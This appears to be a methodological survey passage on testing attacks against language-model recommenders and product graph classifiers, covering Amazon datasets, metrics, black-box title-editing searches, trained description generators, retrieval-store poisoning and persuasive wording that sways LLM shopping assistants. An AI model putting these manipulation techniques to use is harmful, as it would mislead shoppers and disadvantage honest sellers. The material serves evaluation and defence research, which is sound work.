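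Researchers also choose which fields the model receives. Hou and colleagues use only the title because it is the field most products have, and they found that adding the description didn't consistently improve recommendations. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* uses much more information about each product, including the names of up to three products that customers bought with it. If the garlic press is one of the three for the cutting board, changing the press's title also changes the cutting board's text.

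### Product graphs

The standard Amazon graph for node classification is ogbn-products, which *Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020) adapted from earlier work. It has 2,449,029 products and 61,859,140 links. Each link joins two products that customers bought together, and each product's label is one of 47 top-level categories. The benchmark represents each product description as 100 numbers computed from word counts. These numbers can't be turned back into sentences, so a test of manipulated text also needs the original descriptions.

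*TrustGLM* lists this graph under "Amazon Review" and uses it to represent "the Amazon Review Graph". The name is misleading because the nodes aren't reviews, the links don't connect reviewers, and the text comes from the seller. A reader who took it literally would imagine the attacker as a paid reviewer, but the seller is the one who could make these edits.

The versions of ogbn-products also differ enormously in size.

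| Version | Products | Links | Average neighbours | Weight of a product's own text in a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, full graph | 2,449,029 | 61,859,140 | 50.5 | about 2% |
| *TrustGLM* | 54,025 | 144,638, apparently counting each link twice | 2.7 | about 27% |
| Ma and colleagues | 12,011 | 21,987 | 3.7 | about 21% |

(The last column applies the $1/(n+1)$ rule to a product with the average number of neighbours. *TrustGLM* counts each link twice in its citation graphs, so its Amazon count probably works the same way.)

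The smaller graphs hold 2.2% and 0.5% of the products. Sampling removes links to products outside the sample, which leaves a typical product with three or four neighbours instead of fifty. In a GNN that takes a plain average, a rewritten description then counts for more than ten times as much as in the full graph, and a false link also has far more influence. Ma and colleagues took a sample so that the attacks would run efficiently, which is a fair reason, but the percentages they report don't carry over to a graph with two million products.

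Five other Amazon graphs, from a separate benchmark called CSTAG, include readable text. *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) describes each one as drawn from a single Amazon department.

| Graph | Department | Products | Categories | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | Books | 41,551 | 12 | Title and description |
| Children | Books | 76,875 | 24 | Title and description |
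| Computers | Electronics | 87,229 | 10 | One user review |
| Photo | Electronics | 48,362 | 12 | One user review |
| Fitness | Sports | 173,055 | 13 | Missing from the usual short description |

In all five graphs, a node is a product, and a link means that customers often bought or viewed the two products together. Viewing is free, so an attacker may only need accounts that open both product pages to create a false link, whereas in ogbn-products the accounts would have to buy both products.

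The labels are also narrower than in ogbn-products. *Are Large Language Models In-Context Graph Learners?* (2025) explains that the book graphs use third-level categories, so a successful attack on History can only move a book from one kind of history to another, not to an unrelated category such as Camping.

*Generalizing Graph Foundation Models via Hyperbolic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the same rule for Computers as for Photo, which is to use the most upvoted review or a random one. *TrustGLM* includes Computers, but ogbn-products is the only Amazon graph on which it runs its text attacks, so its Amazon results cover altered descriptions but not altered reviews.

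Published descriptions of these graphs disagree about where the text comes from. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) gives the text of Children as title and description, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroGAR*, label the text of both Children and History as product reviews. A tester should check the data file before deciding who the attacker is. This is also necessary for Fitness, because the short descriptions give its nodes, links and labels but not the source of its text.

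Papers also report different link counts for the same dataset. For History, *ZeroGAR* reports 251,590 links, *Generalizing Graph Foundation Models via Hyperbolic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports 358,574, and *LLM as GNN* reports 503,180. The largest figure is exactly twice the smallest, so it must count every link in both directions. The middle one may come from a raw list in which some pairs appear once and others twice. If a tester sets the attack budget at 5% of History's links, that could mean about 12,600 or 25,200 changes, depending on which count is used.

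Other graphs have nearly identical names. *TrustGLM*'s Amazon-Computers graph has raw text, but the "Amazon-Computers" graph in *Graph Sparsification for Enhanced Conformal Prediction in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) is a different one that represents products by word counts from their reviews. *Graph Neural Network for Product Recommendation on the Amazon Co-purchase Graph* (2025) uses another network, with 548,552 products, 1,788,725 links and no information about users.

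A tester can also build a graph. *TACO-Graph* (2026) derives 26 graphs from one set of Amazon Sports reviews by varying what counts as a node, what counts as a link and how much text each node carries. The History data yield only eight, partly because they have no column for authors or reviewers, which two of the three node types require. Naming Amazon Sports as the test data therefore doesn't identify which of the 26 graphs was used.

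### What the data leave out

Testers treat each review in the review collections as a purchase. The data omit purchases by customers who wrote no review, as well as products that shoppers looked at but didn't buy.

No Amazon data release records what Amazon showed people. When a paper reports that a new title raised a product's exposure, it means that the product entered more of the lists that the researchers' own model computed. A shopper may never scroll down to place 43, and in a working shop, stock, price and advertising also affect what appears.

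The data also has no record of seller edits. Each product has only one title, so researchers can't see how sellers rewrite listings or what happens to sales afterwards. They use algorithms to produce the rewrites instead, and these may not resemble any that sellers have made.

The economists who watched the Facebook groups found that about half of the reviews on products with bought reviews stayed up. An unmodified dataset presumably already contains some bought reviews, so an experiment that adds fake ones measures the effect of adding more.

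Some of these gaps have partial remedies. *Amazon-M2* (Jin, Mao and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include Amazon researchers, contains shopping sessions in several languages. For search, Hou and colleagues used product IDs to link real product queries from the ESCI collection to the 2023 reviews. Those queries are short, averaging about 22 characters.

To imitate longer requests, Hou and colleagues had ChatGPT turn more than 20,000 five-star reviews into first-person requests for a product. The scores of eleven language models on these synthetic requests correlated at 0.94 with their scores on real film requests from Reddit. This is encouraging for testing shopping assistants, but films differ greatly from household products, and agreement on ordinary requests doesn't guarantee agreement under attack.

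### Splits and memorised products

The way testers split data into training and test sets can change the result by more than many attacks do. Hu and colleagues trained a GNN, GraphSAGE, twice on ogbn-products, each time on 8% of the products. GraphSAGE classified 88.20% of the test products correctly after training on a random 8%, but only 78.50% after training on the best-selling 8%. They prefer the sales split because shops label their important products first and leave the rest to the model.

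Ma and colleagues split the products at random, with 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Their test products therefore resemble their training products more closely than a shop's unlabelled products would. A random split makes obscure listings, whose sellers have more to gain from an attack, look easier to classify than they are.

Recommender tests usually hold back each shopper's last purchase, so a model can end up training on data from after the purchase it has to predict. For example, if one shopper's last review dates from 2009 and others wrote reviews until 2014, the model learns from 2014 reviews and then has to predict a 2009 purchase. In a poisoning test, fake reviews from 2014 could then alter a recommendation made five years earlier. Hou and colleagues avoid this by using the same two cutoff dates for all shoppers, 11 August 2021 and 16 July 2022. Poisoning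 tests should also use shared cutoff dates.

Language models may also have seen the data before the test began. Ma and colleagues warn that the training text of large models probably includes ogbn-products, with its correct categories. A model that remembers a famous product could label it correctly from the name alone and ignore the altered part of the description. It would then look more robust than it would be on a listing from last week. Their answer was to add a citation graph of papers from 2023 or later, after the September 2021 cutoff of GPT-3.5. (The later section on poisoned graph data covers whether memorised answers explain the robustness they measured.)

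The 2023 Amazon release ends in September 2023, and most models in use in 2026 have learned from later text, so the release contains no data newer than their training text. A tester could invent products instead, but those would have no real purchase history.

### Choosing the target products

The same attack can look strong or weak depending on which products the tester promotes. Zhang and colleagues promoted a random tenth of the products in each dataset. In a separate experiment they compared the 150 most popular products with the 150 least popular, and the popular ones gained more exposure in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack. Zhao and colleagues promoted only five products, chosen from the least popular in the catalogue.

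Different target products correspond to different sellers. A random product reasonably represents the average listing, and an unpopular one represents a seller who needs help. A popular product may matter most to other sellers, because it already has enough sales to climb further.

When a test uses only five unpopular products, one title that happens to be easy to improve may produce most of the average gain. The choice of the "least popular" products may also be close to arbitrary after filtering. Zhao and colleagues' Beauty products each have at least five interactions and average only 6.5, so many presumably tie for least popular. They averaged their results over three runs, which reduces the effect of random variation in training but doesn't help if all three runs used the same five products. A tester can draw several sets of targets and report how much the results vary between them.

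Large target sets cause another problem, because each shopper's list has a fixed number of places. Zhang and colleagues count an attack on their full-ranking recommender as successful when the product's exposure in top-50 lists rises by five percentage points. A tenth of the products in the Beauty data is 1,210. If all of them gained five points at once, they would fill about 60 additional places in an average list of 50, which is impossible. So a success rate can only describe products that the tester attacks one at a time. If many sellers attack at once, their products push each other out of the lists, so a report should state whether the tester attacked products one at a time or together.

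When choosing target products for classifiers, the number of links matters as much as popularity. Ma and colleagues aim their targeted link attacks at products with more than ten neighbours, in a graph where the average is below four. In a plain average over such a product and its neighbours, the product's own text has a weight of at most one twelfth. A text attack on the same targets would therefore make the classifier look robust, largely because the targets have so many neighbours. The classification of a new listing with one link or none would be much easier to change.

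Rare categories also need checking. *Hierarchical Prototype Networks for Continual Graph Representation Learning* (2021) leaves out one of the 47 categories in ogbn-products because that category contains only one product.

### Measuring promotion

The **exposure rate** of product $i$ is the share of users who get it in their top-$K$ list:

$$\text{exposure}_i = \frac{\text{users whose top-}K\text{ list contains } i}{\text{all users}}$$

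Zhang and colleagues use $K = 50$. The **hit ratio** in Zhao and colleagues' tests is the same idea with lists of 10 and 50. (In ordinary recommender research, the hit ratio asks whether the list contains the product the shopper really bought next. Under a promotion attack it asks about the attacker's product.)

A random product's exposure before an attack depends almost entirely on the length of the recommendation lists and the size of the catalogue. If every shopper gets a list of 50 products from a catalogue of 12,101, the average product appears in 50/12,101, or 0.41%, of lists, whichever recommender produced them. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.46% for their random Beauty targets before the attack. For Sports, the same calculation gives 0.27%, and they measured 0.28%. A bigger catalogue lowers the starting exposure, so the same absolute gain is a larger percentage increase.

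Suppose a shop has 20,000 shoppers, and a garlic press is in the top 50 for 60 of them, or 0.3%. After a rewrite, it is in the top 50 for 300 shoppers, or 1.5%. A paper could accurately report this as a 400% rise or as a rise of 1.2 percentage points, which is 240 more shoppers, some of whom would have to scroll to place 50 to see it. A best-selling saucepan that goes from 20% to 21.2% also gains 1.2 points and 240 shoppers, but its relative rise is only 6%.

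| Product | Before | After | Relative rise | Absolute rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garlic press | 0.3% (60 shoppers) | 1.5% (300) | 400% | 1.2 points |
| Saucepan | 20% (4,000 shoppers) | 21.2% (4,240) | 6% | 1.2 points |

The relative and absolute figures are both useful. The relative figure shows how much the recommender's treatment of the product changed, and the absolute figure is closer to what the seller gains. I would distrust an abstract that gives only the relative figure.

 

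Relative changes in hit ratio are unstable when the starting value is near zero. Before any attack, Zhao and colleagues' Beauty targets had a top-10 hit ratio of 0.0105%, or about four users out of 40,226, so one more user would raise it by nearly a quarter. On another of their datasets, the hit ratio before the attack was exactly zero, so a relative rise can't be calculated.

Exposure ignores position within the list. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) takes it into account. When only one product counts as relevant, a user contributes

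$$\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

if the product is at place $r$ within the top $K$, and zero otherwise, and the measure averages this over all users. First place is worth 1, third place 0.5, tenth place 0.29 and fiftieth place 0.18.

Attack studies use NDCG in two opposite ways. Zhao and colleagues treat the attacker's product as the relevant one, so a higher NDCG means a stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues treat the shopper's real next purchase as relevant and hope that NDCG stays the same, because a shop might notice if its recommendations got worse overall.

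For top-10 lists, the formula keeps NDCG between 0.29 and 1 times the hit ratio. Zhao and colleagues' Beauty results fall outside this range. Their NDCG after the attack is 0.0408, above the hit ratio of 0.0405, and their NDCG before it is 0.0024, less than 0.29 times the hit ratio of 0.0105. They may have scored the five targets together in a way the textbook formula doesn't cover, or the table may contain an error. Until that is clear, their hit ratios are easier to interpret.

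Average rank is the target's mean position across all users' complete rankings. It shows progress that exposure misses, but it can also mislead. For example, if the press moves from position 4,000 to 2,000 for 19,900 users but falls from 5 to 60 for the other 100, its average rank halves while its top-50 exposure drops from 0.5% to zero.

Both average rank and exposure require a full ranking of the catalogue. Only one of the four recommenders that Zhang and colleagues attacked could produce that ranking. For the other three, they report what they call purchasing propensity, the model's average predicted probability that a user will interact with the product. This number has no fixed scale. For TALLRec, the Yes-or-No recommender, the targets averaged 0.04 on Sports and 0.55 on Toys before any attack. A rise to 0.60 on Toys might move a product past hundreds of rivals or past none, depending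 on how closely the other products' scores are clustered.

### Measuring wrong labels

Accuracy is the share of test products that the classifier labels correctly. The relative drop in accuracy is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

The attack success rate is usually the share of attacked products, among those the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, that it labels wrongly afterwards.

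Take an invented test set of 1,000 products, of which the classifier labels 800 correctly.

| Products the attacker edits | Correct labels turned wrong | Wrong labels turned correct | Accuracy after | Relative drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 800 with correct labels | 200 | 0 | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 64% | 20% | 25% |
| 100 at random, 80 with correct labels | 60 | 0 | 74% | 7.5% | 75% |

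In the top row, the two measures must agree because the attacker edits exactly the products that count towards accuracy. In the middle row, 40 edits accidentally correct mistakes, which raises accuracy but doesn't affect the success rate. The bottom row has the most effective attack but the smallest drop in accuracy, because the attacker didn't edit 900 of the products.

*TrustGLM* is close to the top row for its text attacks. It attacks only a 10% sample of the correctly classified test products and scales the result to the full set, so its relative drops equal its success rates. For its link attacks, it instead counts every targeted node in the numerator of the success rate, so the text and link success rates aren't comparable.

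*ZeroGAR* is close to the bottom row. It rewrites the text of 10%, 20% or 40% of the test products and measures accuracy on all of them. If the classifier ignores neighbours and the attacker picks products at random, rewriting 10% can lower accuracy by at most about 10% in relative terms. A relative drop of 8% at that budget would mean the attack nearly always worked.

Rewriting one product's text can also change the labels of its neighbours. When the seller rewrote the garlic press in the earlier example, the press kept its label but the corkscrew's label changed. The success rate for the press was therefore zero, and the damage appears only in the accuracy over the whole graph.

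A relative drop also depends on the classifier's initial accuracy. Before any attack, one of *TrustGLM*'s models correctly labelled 79.98% of its ogbn-products sample and another labelled 24.56%. Losing five percentage points would be a relative drop of 6% for the first and 20% for the second. The weaker model could also appear robust because it had few correct answers to lose.

Finally, all these measures count any wrong label as a success. A seller who wants the press classified under Camping gains nothing if it is classified under Books, so a test of that seller's attack should count only changes to Camping.

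### Measuring concealment

An attack that moderators would easily spot is less of a threat, so researchers also measure how much the text changed and how natural it looks.

Semantic similarity compares the embeddings of the old and new text, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Lexical similarity compares the words, and Zhao and colleagues define it as the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of distinct words across both. For Beauty, they accept a new title only if its semantic similarity is at least 0.9 and its lexical similarity is at least 0.7.

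Like embedding similarity, the lexical rule can reject a true edit and pass a false one. "Stainless steel garlic press" has four words. Adding "dishwasher safe" gives six, so the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67, and the rule rejects the addition. Replacing "steel" with "titanium" in a title of twelve different words leaves eleven shared words out of thirteen, a similarity of 0.85, so the false title passes. Zhao and colleagues lower the lexical threshold to 0.3 for their two datasets with shorter titles, which adjusts for length but does not check whether the claim is true.

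Zhang and colleagues report cosine similarity and ROUGE, another score for overlapping words. They also count the words changed, on average between two and five per title. Swapping two letters and replacing the name of a material count equally, since each changes one word. The count should also appear beside the title's length, because three changes in a five-word title leave little of the original.

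Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here $w_t$ is the $t$-th token and $T$ the number of tokens. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Product titles have higher perplexity than fluent prose because they are strings of brands, sizes and part names. Using GPT-Neo, Zhang and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 612 for unaltered Beauty titles, 2,159 for Sports and 4,060 for Toys. When ChatGPT rewrote the titles to be more attractive, the averages fell in all three datasets. A filter for high perplexity would therefore reject many honest toy sellers' titles and let the rewrites through.

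None of these scores measures whether a person would notice the altered text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their altered titles are acceptable to human readers, but all their measures of concealment are automatic. Researchers who test this with people have to decide whether participants should act as, for example, shoppers or moderators, because a shopper sees only the new title, while a moderator may see the old one beside it, which makes a swapped word much easier to catch.

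The raters should also see unaltered titles, without knowing which titles were altered, because genuine Amazon titles often look strange. If they flag 30% of the altered toy titles and 26% of the genuine ones, the attack is well hidden, even if its titles look odd as examples in a paper.

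## Testing a recommender with rewritten titles and descriptions

The simplest text attack changes the titles or descriptions of some products without changing the trained recommender. The tester then compares the rankings before and after. The size of the effect depends largely on how the attacker chose the new wording. Some attackers query the recommender many times and keep whatever raises the score, while others write something more persuasive. The effect is much weaker if the shop then retrains the recommender on the altered titles, as the next section explains.

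### Finding a title by trial and error

A black-box text attack is a program that edits a text step by step and checks how each edit changes the model's output. Zhang and colleagues borrowed such programs from research on text classifiers to attack recommenders built on language models. They describe their work as the first attack on such recommenders.

Suppose a listing titled "Stainless steel garlic press" is in the top 50 for 0.3% of shoppers. The program first queries the recommender four times, removing a different word each time, to find which word affects this exposure most. If that word is "press", the program collects up to 50 words with similar embeddings as possible replacements. It discards those that are a different part of speech or change the title's meaning too much. It then tries the rest, perhaps six of them, and keeps the one that raises the exposure most, say to 0.9%.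 It has now used ten queries to change one word, and it goes on to the next. It stops when the exposure has risen by a set amount or no words are left to try.

These programs differ mainly in the edits they propose. TextFooler replaces a word with one that has a similar embedding, as in the example. BertAttack has a language model fill the gap left by the word. DeepWordBug adds typos, and PuncAttack inserts punctuation inside words.

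In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, each query returned a product's average exposure across a random tenth of all users. For the Beauty data, one query therefore required about 2,236 top-50 lists, and the 104 queries that TextFooler used per title required roughly 233,000 lists for one product. A seller with five accounts can't collect that many. The researchers acknowledge that querying a large working recommender is difficult, but the query counts in their tables understate the difficulty.

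### Altered titles on four recommenders

Zhang and colleagues attacked four recommenders by altering only product titles in the Beauty, Toys and Sports categories. RecFormer represents products by their text, and TALLRec answers Yes or No. P5 uses one language model for several recommendation tasks, with a different prompt for each. CoLLM adds vectors learned from purchase records to the TALLRec prompt.

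They tested RecFormer with its general pretrained weights and again after fine-tuning it on the relevant product category. The results for Beauty follow.

| Change to the titles | Queries per product (general / fine-tuned) | Exposure, general RecFormer | Exposure, fine-tuned RecFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.458% | 0.432% |
| Praise words added at the end | 0 | 0.389% | 0.390% |
| ChatGPT rewrite | 0 | 0.583% | 0.356% |
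| PuncAttack | 73 / 73 | 1.654% | 1.270% |
| DeepWordBug | 47 / 49 | 2.134% | 1.348% |
| BertAttack | 209 / 215 | 2.705% | 1.949% |
| TextFooler | 104 / 116 | 2.844% | 1.886% |

The best-known result, a rise from 0.458% to 2.844% when TextFooler changed 3.7 words per title, is for the general RecFormer. The fine-tuned version recommends more accurately, with an NDCG more than twice as high, and the attack gained 1.5 percentage points against it, compared with 2.4 against the general version. A shop with its own purchase records would presumably fine-tune, so the last column better indicates what a seller could gain.

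The attackers set the program to stop once a product's exposure had risen by five points, but even the larger average gain was only 2.4 points. Unless some titles lost exposure, fewer than half of the products can have reached that five-point goal.

Typing errors can raise a product's exposure, which is the oddest result in the table because a misspelling wouldn't make a shopper want the product more. In one example, swapping two letters in the title of a toy playset raised its exposure from 1.11% to 7.01%. A misspelled word breaks into different tokens, which changes the title's vector, and the search keeps the misspellings that raise exposure. Correcting the spelling undoes most of these edits but few of the word swaps, as discussed in the section on defences.

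Zhang and colleagues write that even simple word insertion can increase exposure to some extent, but in their tables, adding words of praise never increased RecFormer's exposure. Praise lowered the general model's exposure by 14% on Sports and 15% on Beauty, and left it unchanged on Toys. It lowered the fine-tuned model's exposure in all three categories. For P5 and TALLRec, praise raised the average predicted probability in two of six cases, by at most 3.3%, and lowered it in the other four.

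The search worked on the other recommenders too, although that average probability is the only measure available for them. On Beauty, TextFooler raised it from 0.082 to 0.250 for P5 and from 0.057 to 0.172 for TALLRec. The CoLLM table repeats the P5 table number for number, which must be a copying error. A separate comparison with fake accounts gives different starting values for CoLLM, close to those in the researchers' transfer experiment. There, TextFooler raised CoLLM's probability on Beauty from 0.225 to 0.387. No usable figures exist for how CoLLM responded to praise words or to the ChatGPT rewrites.

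#### Reusing a title on another recommender

An attacker who can't query the shop's model might optimise a title against a different model and hope that it works on both. Zhang and colleagues tested this with TextFooler. Titles optimised against TALLRec also raised the Beauty products' probability on CoLLM, from 0.216 to 0.273, and titles optimised against CoLLM worked on TALLRec. Both recommenders use the language model LLaMA.

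RecFormer uses a different language model, and attacks did not transfer to or from it. Titles optimised against TALLRec cut the Sports products' exposure on RecFormer from 0.198% to 0.086%, so a seller who guessed wrong about the shop's language model would have lost more than half of the exposure. Three recommenders are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that assuming the surrogate and target share a language model favours the attacker.

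#### Fake accounts as a comparison

The researchers compared their title edits with four kinds of fake-account attack. Two follow simple rules, such as having each fake user also buy popular products. The other two use neural networks that learn from 20% of the training data to imitate real users.

All four fake-user attacks were ineffective against the fine-tuned RecFormer. On Beauty, exposure fell from 0.449% to between 0.402% and 0.430%, whereas TextFooler raised it to 1.886%. On Toys, adding 1,000 fake users, about 5% of the real number, raised exposure only from 0.422% to 0.481%, and the recommender's NDCG fell by 7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small effect on exposure to the model's reliance on text. Fake users change which products appear together in training, but not the product's title.

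The fake-account results for TALLRec and CoLLM are erratic. The Beauty targets' probability on TALLRec began at 0.057 and ended between 0.003 and 0.085, depending on the method. On CoLLM, one method raised the Toys targets from 0.384 to 0.496, more than half of TextFooler's gain. These changes don't show whether the attack succeeded, because each method required a new round of training, which can shift every product's score at once, so a higher average probability need not mean a higher rank. Only the RecFormer comparison, which uses positions in a list, supports the claim that fake accounts are a weak attack.

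None of these fake users wrote any text. Zhao and colleagues combine fake accounts with rewritten titles, an attack that belongs with the poisoning tests in the next section.

### Training a model to write the descriptions

A search program changes a few words in one title. Oh and colleagues instead trained a language model to write whole descriptions that rank well, and called the method ATR. It has two phases. In the first, a small model such as OPT-350M learns the style of the shop's descriptions from public listings. In the second, training continues with a combined loss:

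$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda \sum_{u}\sum_{i} \max\big(R_u - \Theta(u,i) + m,\ 0\big)$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual next-word prediction loss, which keeps the text fluent. In the second term, $\Theta(u,i)$ is the recommender's score of target product $i$ for user $u$, $R_u$ is the highest score it gives any product for that user, $m = 0.01$ is a small margin, and $\lambda = 1.0$ sets the balance between the two terms.

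Suppose the recommender predicts star ratings, its highest prediction for one shopper is 4.50, and it predicts 4.26 for the garlic press. The second term is 4.50 − 4.26 + 0.01, or 0.25. A description that raises the press's prediction to 4.40 cuts the term to 0.11. At 4.51 or above the term is zero, so it no longer pushes the prediction up for a shopper who would already see the press in first place.

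Both phases matter, but the second matters far more. On Amazon Books, the target products had an average rank of 542.5 with their original descriptions. The first phase alone made this slightly worse, at 550.5, while the second phase alone improved it to 398.0 and the two together improved it to 366.0. The average predicted rating rose only from 4.26 to 4.40 stars, but that was enough to improve the rank this much because so many books have nearly the same score.

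Oh and colleagues tested four recommenders. HybridMF predicts ratings from text and user data, and UniSRec predicts the next purchase from a sequence of product texts. AMR is a rating model trained to withstand small changes in its inputs, and FDSA is a sequence model that uses product IDs as well as text. The table gives the average rank of the target books, where a lower number is better for the seller.

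| Recommender | Original description | GPT-4 rewrite, no access | ATR through a surrogate | ATR with full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 542.5 | 579.4 | 385.0 | 366.0 |
| UniSRec | 552.1 | 522.8 | 456.5 | 394.8 |
| AMR | 549.0 | 542.6 | 529.2 | 497.1 |
| FDSA | 550.4 | 549.7 | 540.1 | 514.7 |

#### What the ranks mean

The Amazon Books test used about 10,000 products, and the targets were a random 1% of them, or about 100. If the recommender had ranked the whole catalogue, the targets' average rank would have been near 5,000. Ranks around 550 suggest that each shopper's list came from a pool of about 1,000 candidates. That pool size also fits the top-20 lists, where targets filled 10.9% of the places before the attack, about what 100 targets in a pool of 1,000 would fill by chance.

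After the attack with full access, 55.9% of those places in HybridMF's lists went to the targets, the books whose descriptions the attacker had rewritten. That figure is alarming, but it applies to an attacker who controls a tenth of the candidates and rewrites the descriptions of that tenth together. A seller with one book would face a different pool and get a different result, which can't be inferred from this experiment.

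#### Why two recommenders barely moved

ATR improved the average rank by 33% on HybridMF and 28% on UniSRec, but by only 9% on AMR and 6% on FDSA. On AMR, the share of top-20 places held by the target books fell slightly. Oh and colleagues suggest that AMR's training had already exposed it to disturbed text features, and that FDSA's scores depend mostly on product IDs, so changing the text has little effect.

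Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't run an experiment to tell them apart. A tester could do so by replacing every description with the same neutral sentence and measuring how much the rankings change. If they hardly change, the model is ignoring text in general, and its robustness isn't evidence that it would resist manipulation if the shop gave text more weight.

#### How much the black-box attacker knew

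Without access to the recommender, the attacker trains ATR against a surrogate. According to the paper's appendix, the attacker collects the surrogate's training data through as many as 5,000 invented user profiles, with up to 50 interactions or queries each. For HybridMF and AMR, the attacker also receives the predicted scores. That is far more information than the paper's threat model allows, since it limits the seller to ranks.

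The attacker also knows in advance whether the target recommender uses purchase sequences. If it does, the surrogate is a UniSRec model, so in the test on UniSRec the surrogate and the target share an architecture. This makes the UniSRec result of 456.5 the least convincing of the black-box figures. The HybridMF result of 385.0 is stronger evidence because the surrogate has a different design from the target.

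With a second text generator, POINTER, the attack on HybridMF worked better through the surrogate (380.7) than with full access (464.7). Full access should not hurt a competent attacker, so the difference probably reflects how well each training run happened to go. Small gaps between the two columns of the table may have the same cause.

#### Whether people noticed

Five people each judged descriptions of 20 books or other products. For each product, they saw the original, a rewrite by the older language model GPT-2, and an ATR rewrite, without knowing which was which, and chose the most realistic. They chose ATR 32 times and GPT-2 nine times. Oh and colleagues present this as evidence that people accept the rewrites.

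Five raters judged 20 products each, making 100 choices in all. They chose ATR's text 32 times and GPT-2's 9 times, so they presumably chose the original the other 59 times. If the raters had been unable to tell ATR's text from the original, the 91 choices that didn't go to GPT-2 should have split about evenly between the two. A split at least as uneven as 59 to 32 would then happen less than 1% of the time. The raters could often tell the difference, even though they had no training in spotting altered text and GPT-2 was a weak competitor.

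Realistic rewrites can also be inaccurate. Oh and colleagues report that some rewrites contain invented content, and that a variant of ATR in which a large language model imitates a few successful rewrites often produced unrelated descriptions. They argue that invention matters less to an attacker, who mainly wants to promote the product. It matters a great deal to an evaluator, because an invented plot in the description could get a book returned. A test that counts only factually correct rewrites would therefore probably report a smaller effect.

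### Descriptions in a retrieval store

Some recommenders first retrieve a few dozen candidates by comparing embeddings and then have a language model arrange them. An altered description can affect both steps. Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, tested this design on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They had a language model alter about 10% of the words in a film's description, by adding emotional words, borrowing phrases from the descriptions of popular films, or both. They then rebuilt the index with the new text. (They call this poisoning, although rebuilding an index changes no weights.)

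The outcome depended on the embedding model. With OpenAI's embeddings, the edits improved the average rank of unpopular films in eight of nine comparisons. The combined method moved their average rank from 31.5 to 25.2 among the retrieved candidates, and from 7.0 to 4.7 in one version of the final list. With an open Sentence Transformer model, the edits worsened the average rank in eight of nine comparisons, for example from 21.0 to 32.2 among the candidates.

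The researchers also tried to push popular films down, but in their table the films moved up in 16 of 18 comparisons and down in only two. This contradicts their claim that the combined method was best at pushing films down. The edits contained negative language, but a longer or more emotional description may match more user profiles whatever its tone. The tests show that small edits disturb the rankings, but give little reason to think the attacker controlled the direction.

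Several of these averages may also rest on very few films. One average rank in the final list is exactly 1.00, which is more plausible if only one unpopular film made the list than if several did.

Tests on MovieLens leave the main questions about a shop unanswered. A film description is mostly plot and mood, so emotional words fit naturally, whereas a description of a garlic press includes a material and a size that a shopper can check. Language models are also trained on a lot of text about well-known films, and may rank them partly from memory. Nazary and colleagues mention tests on other datasets but report results only for MovieLens. A repeat on Amazon data should include new products with no reputation.

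In recommenders with memory, the effects of an edit can spread after the first ranking. *VirusCascade* (2026) assumes the attacker is a merchant who can change a product's description, but not its title, category or reviews, and who also interacts with the system through a small number of accounts. The system updates those accounts' memories normally, and measurement starts only after the attacker stops interacting. Comparing rankings immediately after the edit would miss the effects of anything the agents wrote into memory later.

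### Persuasive wording without queries

In the two Amazon recommender studies, nearly all of the attacker's gain came from optimising text against the recommender or a copy of it. On the general RecFormer, a ChatGPT rewrite made without any such access raised the exposure of Beauty products by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for TextFooler. On the fine-tuned version, the ChatGPT rewrite lowered exposure. On Amazon Books, GPT-4's rewrites, also made without access, worsened the average rank on HybridMF by 37 places.

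Amazon Electronics is an exception. GPT-4's rewrites, made without access to the recommender, improved the average rank on HybridMF from 871.6 to 760.8, while ATR through a surrogate reached 726.5. Simply asking a language model for a better description therefore achieved about three quarters of the attack's apparent effect. Electronics listings are often lists of specifications, so perhaps almost any rewrite into sentences helps. This is why an honest rewrite is included as a control.

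General-purpose assistants behave differently. They send a shopper's request to a language model that was not trained on purchase records and reads product descriptions as ordinary text, so persuasive wording alone can change what they recommend.

#### Popularity, scarcity and discounts

Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Beware*, gave six language models a list of ten products and a request such as "I'm looking for a coffee machine". They rewrote one product's description to include a marketing technique, such as a claim of popularity, and repeated the request 100 times, shuffling the products each time. They also paraphrased the other nine descriptions so that the altered one wouldn't stand out by its style. They didn't search for wording that a particular model favoured.

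Claims that many people had bought a product helped with almost every model. In a version in which marketing experts added a single sentence to a coffee machine's description, the machine's recommendation rate rose by between 22 and 42 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Mentioning a discount also helped. Claims that few items were left, or that the product was only for a select group, lowered the rate for every model with a significant change. (One sentence in the paper lists scarcity and exclusivity among the helpful techniques, but the paper's main table and the rest of its text agree that they hurt.)

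In one comparison, mentioning a discount in the description raised recommendations far more than cutting the price did. When the researchers halved a product's price, Claude 3.7 recommended three products more often, by 1.3 points on average. When they kept the price the same but added a discount to the description, usually of about a quarter, five coffee machines gained an average of 37 points. Telling the models to concentrate on product features didn't remove the effects.

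The averages are larger than what a typical seller would gain, because Filandrianos and colleagues average only over products with a statistically significant change. For the largest LLaMA model, popularity claims in the rewritten descriptions added an average of 20.3 points for three of the ten coffee machines. If the other seven didn't change, the average gain across all ten was about six points.

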